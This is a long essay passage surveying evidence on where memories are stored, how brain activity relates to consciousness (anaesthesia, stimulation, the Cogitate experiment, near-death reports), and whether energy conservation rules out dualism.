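These experiments show that activating a small group of cells, chosen only because they were active during an experience, can trigger the behaviour learned from it. They do not show that the memory is stored in those cells. The light sets off activity in much of the rest of the brain, and Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu suggest that the dentate gyrus may be a "gateway" to memories stored more widely. The experiments also leave open whether the mouse recalls an event or has only learned a link between a place and a shock, since only the freezing can be observed.

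### Memories that return under light

*Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia* (Ryan, Roy and colleagues, 2015) reports evidence that a memory can last even when synapses are prevented from strengthening, which is surprising if strengthened synapses store memories. The researchers tagged cells while mice learned to fear a box, then immediately injected some of the mice with anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making proteins. In mice without the drug, the tagged cells grew more spines and stronger synapses. In treated mice they did not, and the mice showed no fear when they returned to the box. But the treated mice froze when the researchers used light to activate the tagged cells.

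Ryan, the lead experimenter, proposes in *Where is the engram* that the strength of synapses controls how easily an animal can reach a memory, while the pattern of connections between cells stores it. *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia*, by Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues, reports a later experiment from the same laboratory that fits this idea. Activating the tagged cells with light could still bring back the memory eight days after training. When the experimenters made those cells grow more spines, the ordinary sight and smell of the box were enough to bring it back.

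Natural forgetting may sometimes be a similar failure of access. Young mice, like young children, soon forget what happens to them. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* describes an experiment that tagged the cells active when 17-day-old mice received shocks in a box. At 63 days, as adults, the mice froze when light reactivated those cells.

Abraham and colleagues raise two doubts about the anisomycin experiment. The drug may not have stopped protein production completely, and the experimenters measured only some of the synapses in the circuit, so others may have stayed strong. Even if Ryan is right, new connections between cells are still synapses, so his result counts against the idea that a memory is a set of synaptic strengths, but hardly against the idea that it is stored in the pattern of connections. His result also complicates the evidence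 for KIBRA and PKMζ, because a mouse that stops avoiding a shock zone may still have the memory but be unable to retrieve it.

Researchers are starting to combine the two approaches. In *Distinct spatial distribution of potentiated dendritic spines in encoding- and recall-activated hippocampal neurons*, Gobbo, Jacob and colleagues (2026) marked both the cells that were active when mice learned to fear a box and the spines that seemed to have strengthened. Strengthened spines were more common on the active cells. The finding is preliminary because each group had only two to four animals, but it is what one would expect if groups of cells hold memories through changes at their synapses.

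### Storage in RNA, DNA and glia

Some biologists think that cells store memories internally, perhaps in the nucleus, and that synapses only express them. Some evidence for this comes from the sea slug *Aplysia*. In 2018 David Glanzman's group gave slugs repeated electric shocks to the tail, which made them withdraw their siphons for longer in response to a light touch. The group extracted RNA, the molecule that carries working copies of genes, from the nervous systems of these slugs and injected it into untrained ones. A day later, the recipients also withdrew their siphons for longer. RNA from untrained slugs had no such effect.

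Abraham and colleagues, who include Glanzman, call this "difficult—perhaps impossible—to reconcile" with synaptic storage. That seems too strong. The trained slugs had become generally more sensitive, which is a very simple kind of memory. In a dish, RNA from trained slugs made sensory neurons easier to excite, which could explain the stronger reflex without the RNA carrying a record of any event. The RNA also strengthened some synapses, but the average change was not statistically significant. Researchers in the 1960s also claimed to have transferred memories between animals, but others could not repeat their results.

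DNA is a more plausible long-term store than RNA, because it lasts as long as the cell does. Cells attach small chemical groups called methyl groups to DNA, which usually makes nearby genes less active. If a cell repairs one strand, it can copy the missing methyl groups from the other, so the pattern survives. In rats and sea slugs, drugs that interfere with methylation disrupted well-established memories.

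In 2025 Johannes Gräff's group in Lausanne tested one such control directly. In tagged cells in mice, they targeted a single gene, *Arc*, with a modified version of the gene-editing tool CRISPR that alters the chemical marks around a gene without changing its sequence. Shutting *Arc* down weakened a fear memory and opening it up strengthened the memory, even some time after learning. They could also reverse the effect in the same animal. This shows that marks on DNA and its packaging can control whether a mouse acts on a memory, but not that they contain the memory, since the *Arc* protein regulates the number of receptors at synapses.

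The main difficulty for any memory store in the nucleus is that learning strengthens some of a neuron's synapses and not others. The nucleus would need a record of which of the neuron's thousands of synapses had been strengthened, and Abraham and colleagues admit that nobody has explained how it could keep one. Cook, who favours storage in the nucleus, adds that information would have to reach the nucleus from the synapses and get back out as spikes within the second or so it takes to remember something.

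Cook notes that a fly larva that learns to avoid an odour can still avoid it as an adult, even though the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. A 2008 experiment on moths also found that a memory survived, after controlling for the possibility that adults were reacting to traces of the odour on their bodies. However, only caterpillars trained in their last larval stage kept the memory, and many of an insect's neurons survive metamorphosis and grow new connections. The memory may depend on those cells, though it is unclear how they would preserve it.

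Glia may also contribute. In 2024 a group at Baylor College of Medicine tagged astrocytes that were active while mice learned to fear a box. Activating these cells later made the mice freeze in a different place, and removing a gene-regulating protein from the cells impaired recall. Other researchers have found that mice unable to make new myelin after learning have a weaker memory a month later. In both cases, the glia may help neurons store or retrieve the memory without holding any of it themselves.

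### What neuroscientists believe

In 2016 a group of prominent researchers wrote that there was a clear consensus that memories are stored in particular assemblies of synapses. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues tested whether this consensus existed by surveying 312 neuroscientists, some of them engram specialists and the rest contributors to a computational neuroscience conference. Of these, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular or subcellular details.

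Most respondents thought that memory doesn't depend on the positions of individual atoms but does depend on structures about 500 nanometres across. They disagreed about what matters between those scales. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare this with genetics. Biologists know that three letters of DNA specify one building block of a protein, but nobody knows the equivalent unit for memory.

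In the same survey, about 46% of respondents agreed that a memory could in principle be read from structure alone, given a complete snapshot of a brain, including its molecules, and 32% disagreed. Respondents then estimated probabilities for a brain preserved perfectly with chemicals and cold, a process that stops all activity.

| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Could anyone in theory decode at least some long-term memories from the preserved brain? | 41% |
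| Could the preserved brain in theory provide enough for a working digital copy, with its memories? | 40% |
| The same, with recordings of that animal's brain cells from before its death? | 62% |
| When is there an even chance that a digital copy of a brain will exist? | Worm 2045, mouse 2065, human 2125 |

The survey is better evidence of how uncertain the field is than of where memories are kept. The answers behind the 41% figure were split, clustering around 10% and 75%. Engram specialists were less optimistic than the others (30% against 50%), although the difference could be due to chance. Some respondents wrote that their answers were guesses, and one called the matter "wild speculation". Only about 12% of the specialists and 7% of the others replied to the invitation.

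### A choice among known processes

The accounts on offer differ mainly in what they take to be the lasting part.

| Account | What lasts | Main evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic strength | Proteins at particular synapses | Weakening and strengthening synapses removed and restored a learned fear | Light recalled a memory after a drug had blocked strengthening |
| Cell ensemble | A group of cells and the connections between them | Reactivating tagged cells produced learned behaviour | It does not specify which physical change holds the group together |
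| Molecules inside the cell | Marks on DNA, or RNA | RNA from trained sea slugs sensitised untrained ones | The nucleus has no known way to record which synapses changed |

The first two are compatible, and the best-supported view at present combines them. Groups of cells store a memory, synapses connect the cells in each group, and the strength of those synapses affects how easily a cue can activate the group. Molecules in the nucleus probably help to maintain this arrangement, and they might store most of a simple memory, such as a more sensitive reflex.

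Synapses seem to have plenty of room for memories, although some people cite enormous memory capacity as a reason to prefer DNA. Cook cites an estimate that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, each able to store around five bits, for a total of roughly 50 terabytes. At ten bits a second, a disputed estimate of the speed of human thought and behaviour, a person would take in less than four gigabytes in a hundred years without sleep.

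Mace and colleagues suggest that an engram is a pattern of causes that different physical structures can produce, so there may be no single kind of structure that stores memories. A memory could then survive changes to its synapses as long as the same cue still led to the same result, much as very different settings produce the same rhythm in the crab's stomach circuit. Memories would also be harder to read from a snapshot of the brain, because the same memory might look different in two people, or in one person ten years apart.

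All of these accounts rely on ordinary chemistry, so the disagreement is about a knowledge gap. If Glanzman or Cook turned out to be right, that would change our understanding of memory but not of physics. Evidence for a causal gap would be quite different, such as a memory that returned after everything in the brain that could have stored it was gone. The closest known case is insect metamorphosis, but many of the old neurons survive it with their DNA intact.

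## What changes in the brain do to consciousness

Stored memories survive when the brain's electrical activity stops, but experience seems to depend on that activity from moment to moment. Much of the evidence comes from people who lost or gained an experience because of a drug, electrode, injury or operation and could describe the change afterwards.

### How anaesthetics work

Many general anaesthetics, including propofol and etomidate, strengthen the response of receptors for GABA, a transmitter that makes neurons less likely to fire. As a result, cells all over the brain fire less. In 2003 experimenters changed a single amino acid in one type of GABA receptor in mice. Doses of propofol and etomidate that stop normal mice from pulling back a pinched paw did not stop these mice, so the drugs must produce at least this effect through that receptor. Ketamine instead works mainly by blocking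 NMDA receptors. Inhaled anaesthetics also open some potassium channels, and a few researchers think they act on microtubules, protein tubes inside the cell.

Anaesthetics also disrupt communication between brain areas. Under propofol, neurons in the cortex alternate slowly between brief firing and silence. Distant areas go silent at different times, so they have trouble exchanging signals. Experimenters can partly reverse these effects while the drug is still being given. In 2020 a group in Wisconsin stimulated the central thalamus, which exchanges signals with much of the cortex, in anaesthetised macaques. The monkeys opened their eyes and moved, then returned to their anaesthetised state when the stimulation stopped.

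An anaesthetised patient who doesn't move may still be aware. To test for this, anaesthetists can put a tight cuff on one arm to keep muscle relaxants out of it, then ask the patient to squeeze a hand. In a 2017 study, 12 of 260 patients did so after doctors had anaesthetised them and inserted a breathing tube.

### What patients report when surgeons stimulate the brain

Surgeons sometimes keep epilepsy patients awake during brain operations and ask what they notice when a weak current enters the cortex. Current in the visual cortex usually makes them see spots of light. In 2012 doctors at Stanford stimulated an area with many cells that respond most strongly to faces, in a patient who was looking at one of the doctors. The patient said that the doctor's face had turned into somebody else's, though nothing else about him had changed. Pretending to switch on the current had no effect.

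The Canadian surgeon Wilder Penfield electrically stimulated the temporal lobes of 520 patients, and 40 of them experienced whole scenes or pieces of music. He could rarely check whether the scenes were real memories. When the current moved a patient's hand, the patient would say that Penfield had done it. Penfield never found a place where stimulation made someone decide or believe something, which was one reason he came to favour dualism.

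In 2009 Michel Desmurget and his colleagues reported that stimulating the parietal cortex gave patients an urge to move. A stronger current made some believe they had moved, although their muscles had stayed still. Stimulating the premotor cortex made patients move without knowing it. An urge is less than a considered decision, so these results only partly answer Penfield. But even if a decision consisted entirely of brain activity, a current that excites thousands of neighbouring cells at once would be unlikely to reproduce the pattern behind it.

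### Blindsight and the divided brain

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex, where most signals from the eyes enter the cortex, say they see nothing in part or all of their visual field. Yet they can often guess correctly where an object is or which way it is moving. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) describes people with this condition, known as blindsight, who can cross a room without bumping into obstacles. Signals from the eyes probably bypass the damaged area. In monkeys with similar damage, blindsight disappears when experimenters silence the part of the thalamus that relays these signals.

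Blindsight suggests that the brain can use visual information to guide behaviour without producing visual experience, so guiding behaviour is not enough to make brain activity conscious. Some philosophers and psychologists object that people with blindsight have faint conscious vision but hesitate to call it seeing. Some patients report a vague sense that something moved, although others deny even that.

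To stop severe seizures from spreading, surgeons have sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of some 200 million fibres that joins the two halves of the cortex. The left half usually controls speech and receives signals from the right side of the visual field. If an experimenter flashes the word "key" on the left, a split-brain patient typically says there was no word, but the left hand, which the right half controls, picks out a key.

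*An open-access multi-site fMRI dataset for investigating conscious visual perception* groups split-brain patients with blindsight patients as people who can respond to things they do not consciously perceive. This may be wrong for split-brain patients, because the right half of the brain might see a word consciously but be unable to say so. In that case, cutting the fibres between the two halves has divided one stream of experience into two. However, in 2017 Yair Pinto and his colleagues described two patients who could report objects anywhere in view, in speech or with either hand, but could not compare an object on the left with one on the right. Whether such patients have one mind or two remains unsettled, but cutting the fibres clearly changes what they can combine in thought.

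### The perturbational complexity index

Doctors need a way to detect consciousness in people who cannot respond. Recording the brain's ordinary activity may not be enough, because similar activity can occur with and without consciousness, as *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* explains. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) instead measures how the brain reacts to a disturbance.

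1. **Stimulate.** A magnetic coil beside the head sends a brief pulse into a small area of cortex.
2. **Record.** An EEG cap records the response for about 300 milliseconds, over many pulses. A computer estimates where in the cortex the response occurs and fills in a grid, with a row for each place and a column for each instant. It enters 1 where activity reliably differs from the activity before the pulse, and 0 elsewhere.
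3. **Compress.** A program like those that make zip files counts how many distinct patterns it needs to rebuild the grid.

The index is then:

PCI = c log₂L / (L × H)

Here c is the number of distinct patterns and L is the number of entries in the grid. H is −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the proportion of 1s. The score is relative to a random grid with the same proportion of 1s, which would score about 1. If only one area responds, the grid is mostly zeros and compresses well. If activity across the whole cortex rises and falls together, the rows repeat and the grid also compresses well. A high score requires many areas to respond in different ways.

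During waking, a pulse sets off activity across several brain areas, but during non-REM sleep the activity stays near the site of stimulation, according to *Assessing Consciousness through Neurofeedback and Neuromodulation*. *Utilization of Single-Pulse Transcranial-Evoked Potentials in Neurological and Psychiatric Clinical Practice* mentions tests with the anaesthetics propofol, xenon and ketamine. In one such experiment, with six people per drug, nobody could respond under any of the three. The index fell under propofol and xenon but stayed high under ketamine, and only the people given ketamine woke up describing vivid dreams. The index therefore seems to track experience and not just responsiveness.

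In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and her colleagues set the threshold at 0.31, based on 150 people's reports of whether they had been conscious. Each person's highest score fell on the correct side every time. The team then tested 38 minimally conscious patients, who show slight and inconsistent signs of awareness, and 36 of them (95%) scored above the threshold. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* reports similar accuracy in a new sample, where 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients (92%) scored above the threshold. Four of 11 patients who showed no behavioural signs of awareness also scored above it. These four may have been conscious but unable to show it, or the index may have been wrong, and nobody can yet check which.

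### The Cogitate test

A measure can track consciousness well without explaining it, and the leading explanations disagree. According to global workspace theory, developed mainly by Stanislas Dehaene, people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely, making it available for speech, memory and decisions. The broadcast begins with a sudden burst of activity, called ignition, in a network that includes the prefrontal cortex. Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory by starting from features of every experience, such as its unity, and asking what a physical system would need to have them. According to this theory, consciousness is integrated information, a measure of how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole. The theory's supporters expect integrated information to be greatest at the back of the cortex.

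Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions in advance, and neutral laboratories tested them in a project called Cogitate. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 participants. Of these, 120 had functional MRI scans, which track blood flow, and 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull.

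Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and pressed a button when they saw a chosen target. The experimenters analysed the other pictures, which needed no response. This mattered because in many earlier experiments people had to report what they saw, and some of the frontal activity recorded in them may have come from the reporting.

| Prediction tested | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
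|---|---|---|
| Where activity reveals what the person sees | Passed: the back of the cortex revealed the type of picture and which way it faced | Mixed: the prefrontal cortex revealed the type, but barely which way it faced |
| How activity follows the picture over time | Passed, though information about which way it faced did not last | Failed: ignition when the picture appeared, but none when it disappeared |
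| Which areas work in step | Failed: no lasting synchrony at the back of the cortex | Mixed: the agreed measure found none with the prefrontal cortex, but another found a brief link |

None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted burst of activity both when a picture appeared and when it disappeared, although the same analysis found that pattern elsewhere in the brain. At the back of the cortex, 25 of 657 electrodes stayed active for as long as the picture was shown.

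Supporters of both theories offered explanations for their failed predictions. Melanie Boly, who supports integrated information theory, told Quanta Magazine that the missing synchrony might be due to limited sampling. This is plausible because one of the connectivity analyses had only 12 electrodes in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. She also claimed the results supported the theory's view that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness, but they don't show that it is sufficient, because every participant also had a working prefrontal cortex.

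Dehaene suggested that people's minds had wandered, so their experience no longer matched the picture when it disappeared. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) set out a similar test in monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They now say that the theory predicts ignition at the end only if the participant notices the change. That may be a fair reading of the theory, but it came after the prediction failed, and it makes the failure weaker evidence against the theory. Ferrante and colleagues object that the switch to a blank screen was a clear change in experience, which the workspace should have registered somehow.

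Other researchers doubted that Cogitate had tested the theories at all. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) points out that the predictions concerned where and when the brain is active, not the theories' central claims. The New York Times (2025) reports that 124 experts signed a letter criticising the experiment and calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact".

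*Two stages of processing for visual awareness* (2026), by Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues, reports early results from Cogitate's second experiment. Faces and objects appeared in the background of a video game, so that players sometimes missed them. On some trials the game stopped and players said whether they had seen anything. Awareness correlated with two changes in brain activity, one about a quarter of a second after the picture appeared and the other from about a third to half a second after. A later wave called the P3b, which workspace theorists had long treated as a sign of conscious access, appeared only when players had to report.

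However, a computer program trained on the trials with reports was used to infer what players saw in the trials without them. If the program relied on the two earlier signals, finding those signals again was partly guaranteed. Another project, INTREPID, is testing integrated information theory against two further theories. Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) published the plan for one of its experiments in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* while still collecting data.

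### What the lack of an agreed theory shows

ScienceAlert cites a 2022 review of 22 brain-based theories of consciousness and a broader 2024 count of more than 200 theories. Part of the disagreement is about what needs explaining. *Illuminating consciousness* notes that workspace theory mainly explains how information becomes available for report, while integrated information theory is meant to explain why a physical system has experience at all. Experimental design also matters. Itay Yaron surveyed more than 400 experiments and found that their methods alone largely predicted which theory the results would support.

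These findings show that nobody knows which brain activity is enough for experience, so anyone who says that brain activity is sufficient is making a general claim and can't specify which activity. The findings don't show that some necessary cause is missing from the brain, because the theories tested so far disagree about which ordinary neural activity matters. Even if the tests had clearly favoured one theory, that might not have settled whether the mind is physical. Integrated information theory, for example, is also compatible with idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental.

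### Does dependence show that the brain is enough?

In The New Atlantis, the clinical neuroscientist Raymond Tallis distinguishes between necessary and sufficient conditions, which is a good objection to arguments based only on anaesthesia and injury. Cutting off the brain's oxygen also ends consciousness, but this shows only that oxygen is necessary for consciousness, not that it is sufficient.

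Stimulation provides better evidence, because adding activity to the brain can add an experience. Tallis accepts this, saying that someone could have the experience of seeing a glass with no glass present if an experimenter were "tickling the relevant neurons". But he denies that anything in the firing of those neurons could make the experience *about* a glass. So he concedes much of what it would take for brain activity to produce the mind, but denies that this activity constitutes the mind or makes it intelligible.

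Stimulating a living person's brain shows only that the extra activity is enough to change experience when everything else about the person is already in place. If people have souls, that includes the soul, and experimenters cannot remove it to see whether the brain works without it. They can only point out that changing the brain changes experience in many specific ways, and that nobody has found anything else that changes experience while the brain stays the same.

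### William James and the brain as a transmitter

The American philosopher and psychologist William James thought this evidence allowed another interpretation. In *Human Immortality* (1898) he accepted that thought is a function of the brain, but distinguished between producing something, as a kettle produces steam, and transmitting it, as coloured glass transmits light. He suggested that the brain might limit and shape a consciousness that already exists elsewhere. Damage to the brain would then change a person's experience just as damage to a radio changes the music. James added that scientists observe only that brain states and mental states vary together, and that it is no easier to understand how a brain could produce consciousness than how it could transmit it.

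The two hypotheses can make different predictions.

| What happens | If the brain produces consciousness | If the brain transmits it |
|---|---|---|
| All relevant brain activity stops | Experience stops | Experience might continue |
| Disease destroys every trace of a memory in the brain | The memory is gone for good | The memory might return |
| No information reaches the senses | The person learns nothing new about the surroundings | The person might learn something new |

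The effects of brain damage fit poorly with the comparison of the brain to a radio receiver. A faulty radio crackles or goes quiet, but it doesn't change the newsreader's opinions, whereas frontotemporal dementia can change what people care about and how they treat their families. Split brains also fit the comparison poorly. Two radios tuned to one station both receive the whole programme, but each half of a divided brain seems to lack some of what the other sees.

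James could reply that the brain gives consciousness its content, as glass gives light its colour. But then memory, character and perception would all depend on the brain, and only bare awareness would come from elsewhere. This version might make the same predictions as the view that the brain produces consciousness. No experiment could refute or support it, and it assumes an extra source of consciousness that explains nothing more about what people do or report.

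### Near-death experiences during cardiac arrest

People who cite near-death experiences as evidence for transmission usually have the first and third predictions in mind. When the heart stops, blood no longer reaches the brain, and the EEG usually goes flat within about 20 seconds. In 2001 the cardiologist Pim van Lommel and his colleagues reported that 62 of 344 resuscitated patients in Dutch hospitals (18%) described an experience such as deep peace, leaving the body or meeting dead relatives.

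Experiences reported from cardiac arrest are difficult to time because patients describe them after they recover. An experience that seems to come from the middle of the arrest may have happened as brain activity faded or returned. To report it, the patient must also remember it, and the brain presumably had to store that memory at some point.

In the AWARE study, published in 2014, Sam Parnia and his colleagues tried to avoid this problem by placing pictures on high shelves, visible only from near the ceiling. Out of 2,060 cardiac arrests, they completed full interviews with 101 survivors. Nine had had near-death experiences, and two of them recalled seeing and hearing their own resuscitation. Both arrests happened in rooms without a shelf. One man's account matched what staff had done, which is suggestive, but he might have pieced it together from sounds.

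The follow-up study, published in 2023, covered 567 cardiac arrests in hospital. Of the 53 patients who survived, 28 gave interviews, and 11 of those had memories that suggested some awareness. During resuscitation, the researchers had displayed images on a tablet and played the names of fruits through headphones. One person identified the fruits, and nobody identified the images. The researchers also recorded brain activity, and in some patients rhythms compatible with consciousness appeared as much as an hour after resuscitation began. The brain can therefore be active after the heart has stopped, presumably because chest compressions push some blood to it. But none of the patients who reported memories had brain recordings, so their brain activity during resuscitation is unknown.

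### Surges in dying brains

Some researchers think a final burst of brain activity might produce near-death experiences. In 2013 Jimo Borjigin's group in Michigan stopped the hearts of nine anaesthetised rats and recorded a brief rise in fast, coordinated activity in all of them. In 2023 the group examined recordings from four comatose patients whose doctors had taken them off ventilators. Two showed a surge of fast activity, including in areas at the back of the cortex that some researchers link to consciousness.

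This shows that a dying brain can be more active than people had assumed, but it is weak evidence about experience. Both patients had a history of seizures, and muscle activity can contaminate fast signals recorded from the scalp. More importantly, neither patient lived to say whether they had experienced anything. The people who have survived to report memories did not have their brain activity recorded, so researchers cannot compare a memory with a recording from the same person.

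### Lucidity shortly before death

The second prediction concerns memories that ought to be gone. Relatives and nurses sometimes describe people with severe dementia who, after years of confusion, suddenly recognise their families and talk normally, then die within hours or days. In 2009 the physician Sandy Macleod described brief periods of unexpected alertness in 6 of 100 consecutive hospice deaths, though not all of the patients had dementia. In 2021 Alexander Batthyány and Bruce Greyson collected reports of such episodes in 124 people with dementia. Observers said that more than 80% of them had seemed to fully regain their memory, speech and sense of where they were.

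The larger number comes from a collection of striking cases, so it doesn't show how often such recoveries happen. The reports also depend on what witnesses remembered, and a relative who hears one clear conversation after years of silence may overestimate how much the patient has recovered. Few if any of the patients had brain recordings or memory tests during the episode.

The reports are surprising if they are broadly accurate, but they don't yet show that memories exist outside the brain. Dementia may block access to some memories before it destroys them. The drug anisomycin seems to have blocked access to a fear memory in mice without destroying it, since the mice recovered the memory when light activated the right cells. A change in stress hormones, inflammation or transmitter levels near death might briefly restore access, although nobody has shown this happening in these patients.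 A case would be much harder to explain this way if the patient recalled details that somebody could check, and scans or a later autopsy showed that the tissue holding those memories had gone. No published case seems to meet both conditions.

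## Whether physics leaves room for a separate mental force

James's idea that the brain transmits consciousness doesn't explain how a mind could move a body. If a mind separate from the brain helps to move the woman's arm towards her coffee, something must happen in her brain that physical processes there would not have produced on their own. Many philosophers think physics already rules out such causal gaps, and their best-known argument for physicalism relies on that claim.

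### The causal argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Mental events have physical effects. The woman's wish for coffee helps to move her arm.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, or has its chances fixed by physical causes. Events in her brain, nerves and muscles are enough to move her arm.
3. Physical effects do not routinely have two separate sufficient causes.
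4. So mental events that have physical effects are themselves physical. Her wish is brain activity, or part of it.

Premise 2 is causal closure. Sophie Gibb's *The Causal Closure Principle* explains premise 3 with the example of two people who independently shoot at the same victim. Both bullets arrive at once, and either would have been enough to kill. Such coincidences happen occasionally, but it would be very strange if one happened every time anyone reached for a cup.

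| Position | Premise rejected | The woman's wish |
|---|---|---|
| Epiphenomenalism | 1 | Her brain produces both the wish and the movement, and the wish does nothing |
| Interactionist dualism | 2, in most versions | Brain activity alone would not have moved her arm |
| Dualism with double causes | 3 | The wish and the brain activity were each enough |
| Physicalism | None | The wish is brain activity |

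Leibniz also rejected premise 1. He thought that minds and bodies never affect each other, and that they stay in step because God set them up that way. According to White (2017), in *Conservation Laws and Interactionist Dualism*, philosophers who resist the conclusion today usually attack premise 3, because most of their colleagues consider it "simply too crazy" to deny closure.

The argument also needs a definition of "physical". If it means whatever present-day physics describes, closure is probably false, since physicists will revise their theories. If it means whatever the final theory will describe, nobody knows what closure claims, and that theory might include minds. Vicente, in *Current Physics and “the Physical”*, instead suggests defining the physical as the quantities that interactions conserve, such as energy, momentum and electric charge, along with the bodies that have them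 and the forces that transfer them. Later theories will probably keep these even if much else changes.

### How closure became believable

David Papineau, one of the argument's main defenders, calls closure a "highly empirical premise" and says informed scientists did not consider the evidence for it complete until some way into the twentieth century.

Descartes's physics seemed to leave room for the mind to act on the brain. He believed that nature conserves the total "amount of motion", meaning size multiplied by speed, regardless of direction. A mind could then steer a particle in the brain without changing its speed. *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain* explains that Leibniz ruled this out by showing that collisions conserve momentum, which has a direction. If a particle heading north at one metre per second turns east at the same speed, its amount of motion stays the same, but something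 else has to gain the northward momentum it lost.

Newton's physics left more room for a mental force, because anyone could propose a new force to explain a new kind of motion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the next restriction to the middle of the nineteenth century, when physicists discovered the conservation of energy. Helmholtz stated the law in general form in 1847. He argued that forces exempt from it, such as the vital forces some biologists believed in, would make perpetual motion possible.

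Papineau admits that conservation of energy alone does not establish closure, because minds might have their own energy and exchange it with the brain. In *The Rise of Physicalism* (2001) he therefore added two arguments from the history of science. One is that forces that once seemed special, such as friction, have turned out to consist of a few basic ones, including gravity and electromagnetism. The other is that physiologists spent more than a century studying living tissue in growing detail, down to the chemistry of single cells, and found only those same forces. He thinks that if special mental forces existed, physiologists should have found them by now.

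White replies that the first argument assumes what it is meant to prove. The reduction of friction is evidence about mental forces only if they resemble friction, which dualists deny. He also describes how physicists might come to accept mental energy. If a brain gained a little energy whenever its owner made a decision, while nothing around it lost any, physicists could attribute the gain to the mind. In 1930, Wolfgang Pauli similarly attributed energy missing from radioactive decays to an unknown particle, the neutrino.

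These replies show that mental energy is possible, but there is no sign of any. Pauli had a measured shortfall in energy to explain, and nobody has measured one in a brain. Papineau's second argument is therefore more important, and its strength depends on how closely physiologists have looked.

### Does energy conservation count against dualism?

Many philosophers make a simpler argument from energy conservation. They say that a non-physical mind that moved matter would create energy, and that no such mind can exist because energy is always conserved. Daniel Dennett wrote that this problem is widely regarded as the "inescapable and fatal flaw of dualism".

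J. Brian Pitts (2019), in *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind*, argues that this objection begs the question, because energy conservation depends on a condition that dualists deny. Energy stays constant if the laws governing a system are the same at all times, and momentum stays constant if they are the same at all places. His example is an object moving up or down under gravity, with energy

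E = ½mv² + mgz

Here m is its mass, v its speed, z its height and g the strength of gravity. If g is constant, E is constant too, because a falling object gains as much energy of motion as it loses in height. If g varies with time, the energy changes at the rate:

dE/dt = mz dg/dt

If gravitational acceleration (g) rose from 9.8 to 9.9 metres per second squared, a one-kilogram ball on a shelf two metres up would gain 0.2 joules of energy without moving. Physicists would conclude that something outside the system was changing g.

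In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that, in all theories of the standard kind, energy and momentum are conserved if the laws are the same at all times and places. She also proved the converse. A mind that acts on one brain, now and then, makes the laws in that brain differ from those elsewhere. So if dualism is true, energy and momentum are not conserved where minds act, and claiming that they are always conserved amounts to denying that such minds exist.

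Conservation also applies separately to every small region, so it can fail in one without failing in others. For any point in space:

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·J = s

Here ρ is the density of energy, J is its flow, ∇·J is the rate at which energy flows away from the point, and s is the rate at which an outside source supplies it. Where s is zero, energy is conserved. A dualist can hold that s is zero everywhere except in parts of a living brain, where it differs very slightly from zero. Such a small failure of conservation, confined to brains, would leave physics, chemistry and economics almost untouched, although the philosopher Mario Bunge feared that all three would collapse if minds could move matter.

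Pitts is right that experiments on steam engines cannot settle the dispute between dualists and physicalists. Both expect energy to be conserved in steam engines, so confirming that it is does not favour either view. A physicalist can still say that a conservation law with no exceptions is simpler than one with exceptions only in brains. That is reasonable, but much weaker than a proof that dualism contradicts physics.

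Conservation of energy at least clarifies what dualists are committed to. Koksvik points out in *Conservation of Energy Is Relevant to Physicalism* that most ways of rearranging a brain would change its energy, so a mind that never changed that energy could make only the few rearrangements that keep the total the same. C. D. Broad had suggested a similar idea in 1925, in which the mind redirects energy without adding any. Dimitrijević (2019) also argues that a mind might redistribute energy, and that the case for closure works only against mental forces that accelerate things as Newton's forces do.

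Pitts's equation creates difficulties for that idea. If energy disappears from one cell and appears in another without travelling between them, conservation fails in both cells, even though the total is the same. Steering energy along a continuous path would avoid this, but it would still usually change momentum, as Leibniz saw. A dualist would be more consistent to accept that conservation fails in the brain.

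General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, makes even that harder. Its equations allow no energy or momentum to enter from outside. Pitts calculated that the simplest sort of mental influence, one described by a single number at each point in space, would therefore have to be the same everywhere and at all times, which is impossible for a human mind's influence. He leaves open whether more complicated influences would face the same restriction.

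### Dualism that accepts closure

Some dualists think they can accept closure and still hold that the mind has physical effects. E. J. Lowe (2000), in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*, argues that physicalists have trouble stating the principle at the right strength. "No physical effect has a non-physical cause" is too strong, because it denies what interactionists believe and makes premise 3 unnecessary. "Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause" is too weak, because it still allows non-physical causes. Suppose that activity in the woman's brain causes a non-physical wish, which then helps to move her arm. The brain activity is a sufficient physical cause of the movement, because it also produced the wish. The wish is not a competing cause, because the brain activity works through it.

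Physicalists could require a sufficient physical cause at every moment before the movement, including the moment of the wish. Lowe considers this extravagant, because there are infinitely many such moments and experimenters have checked only a few. But physics does make this kind of claim, because its equations take a system's state at one instant and give its state, or the chances of each possible state, an instant later. If the physical state of the woman's brain at the moment of her wish did not settle what came next in this way, those equations would be wrong about her brain. Lowe's dualism therefore fits the wording of the weaker principle but still implies a causal gap.

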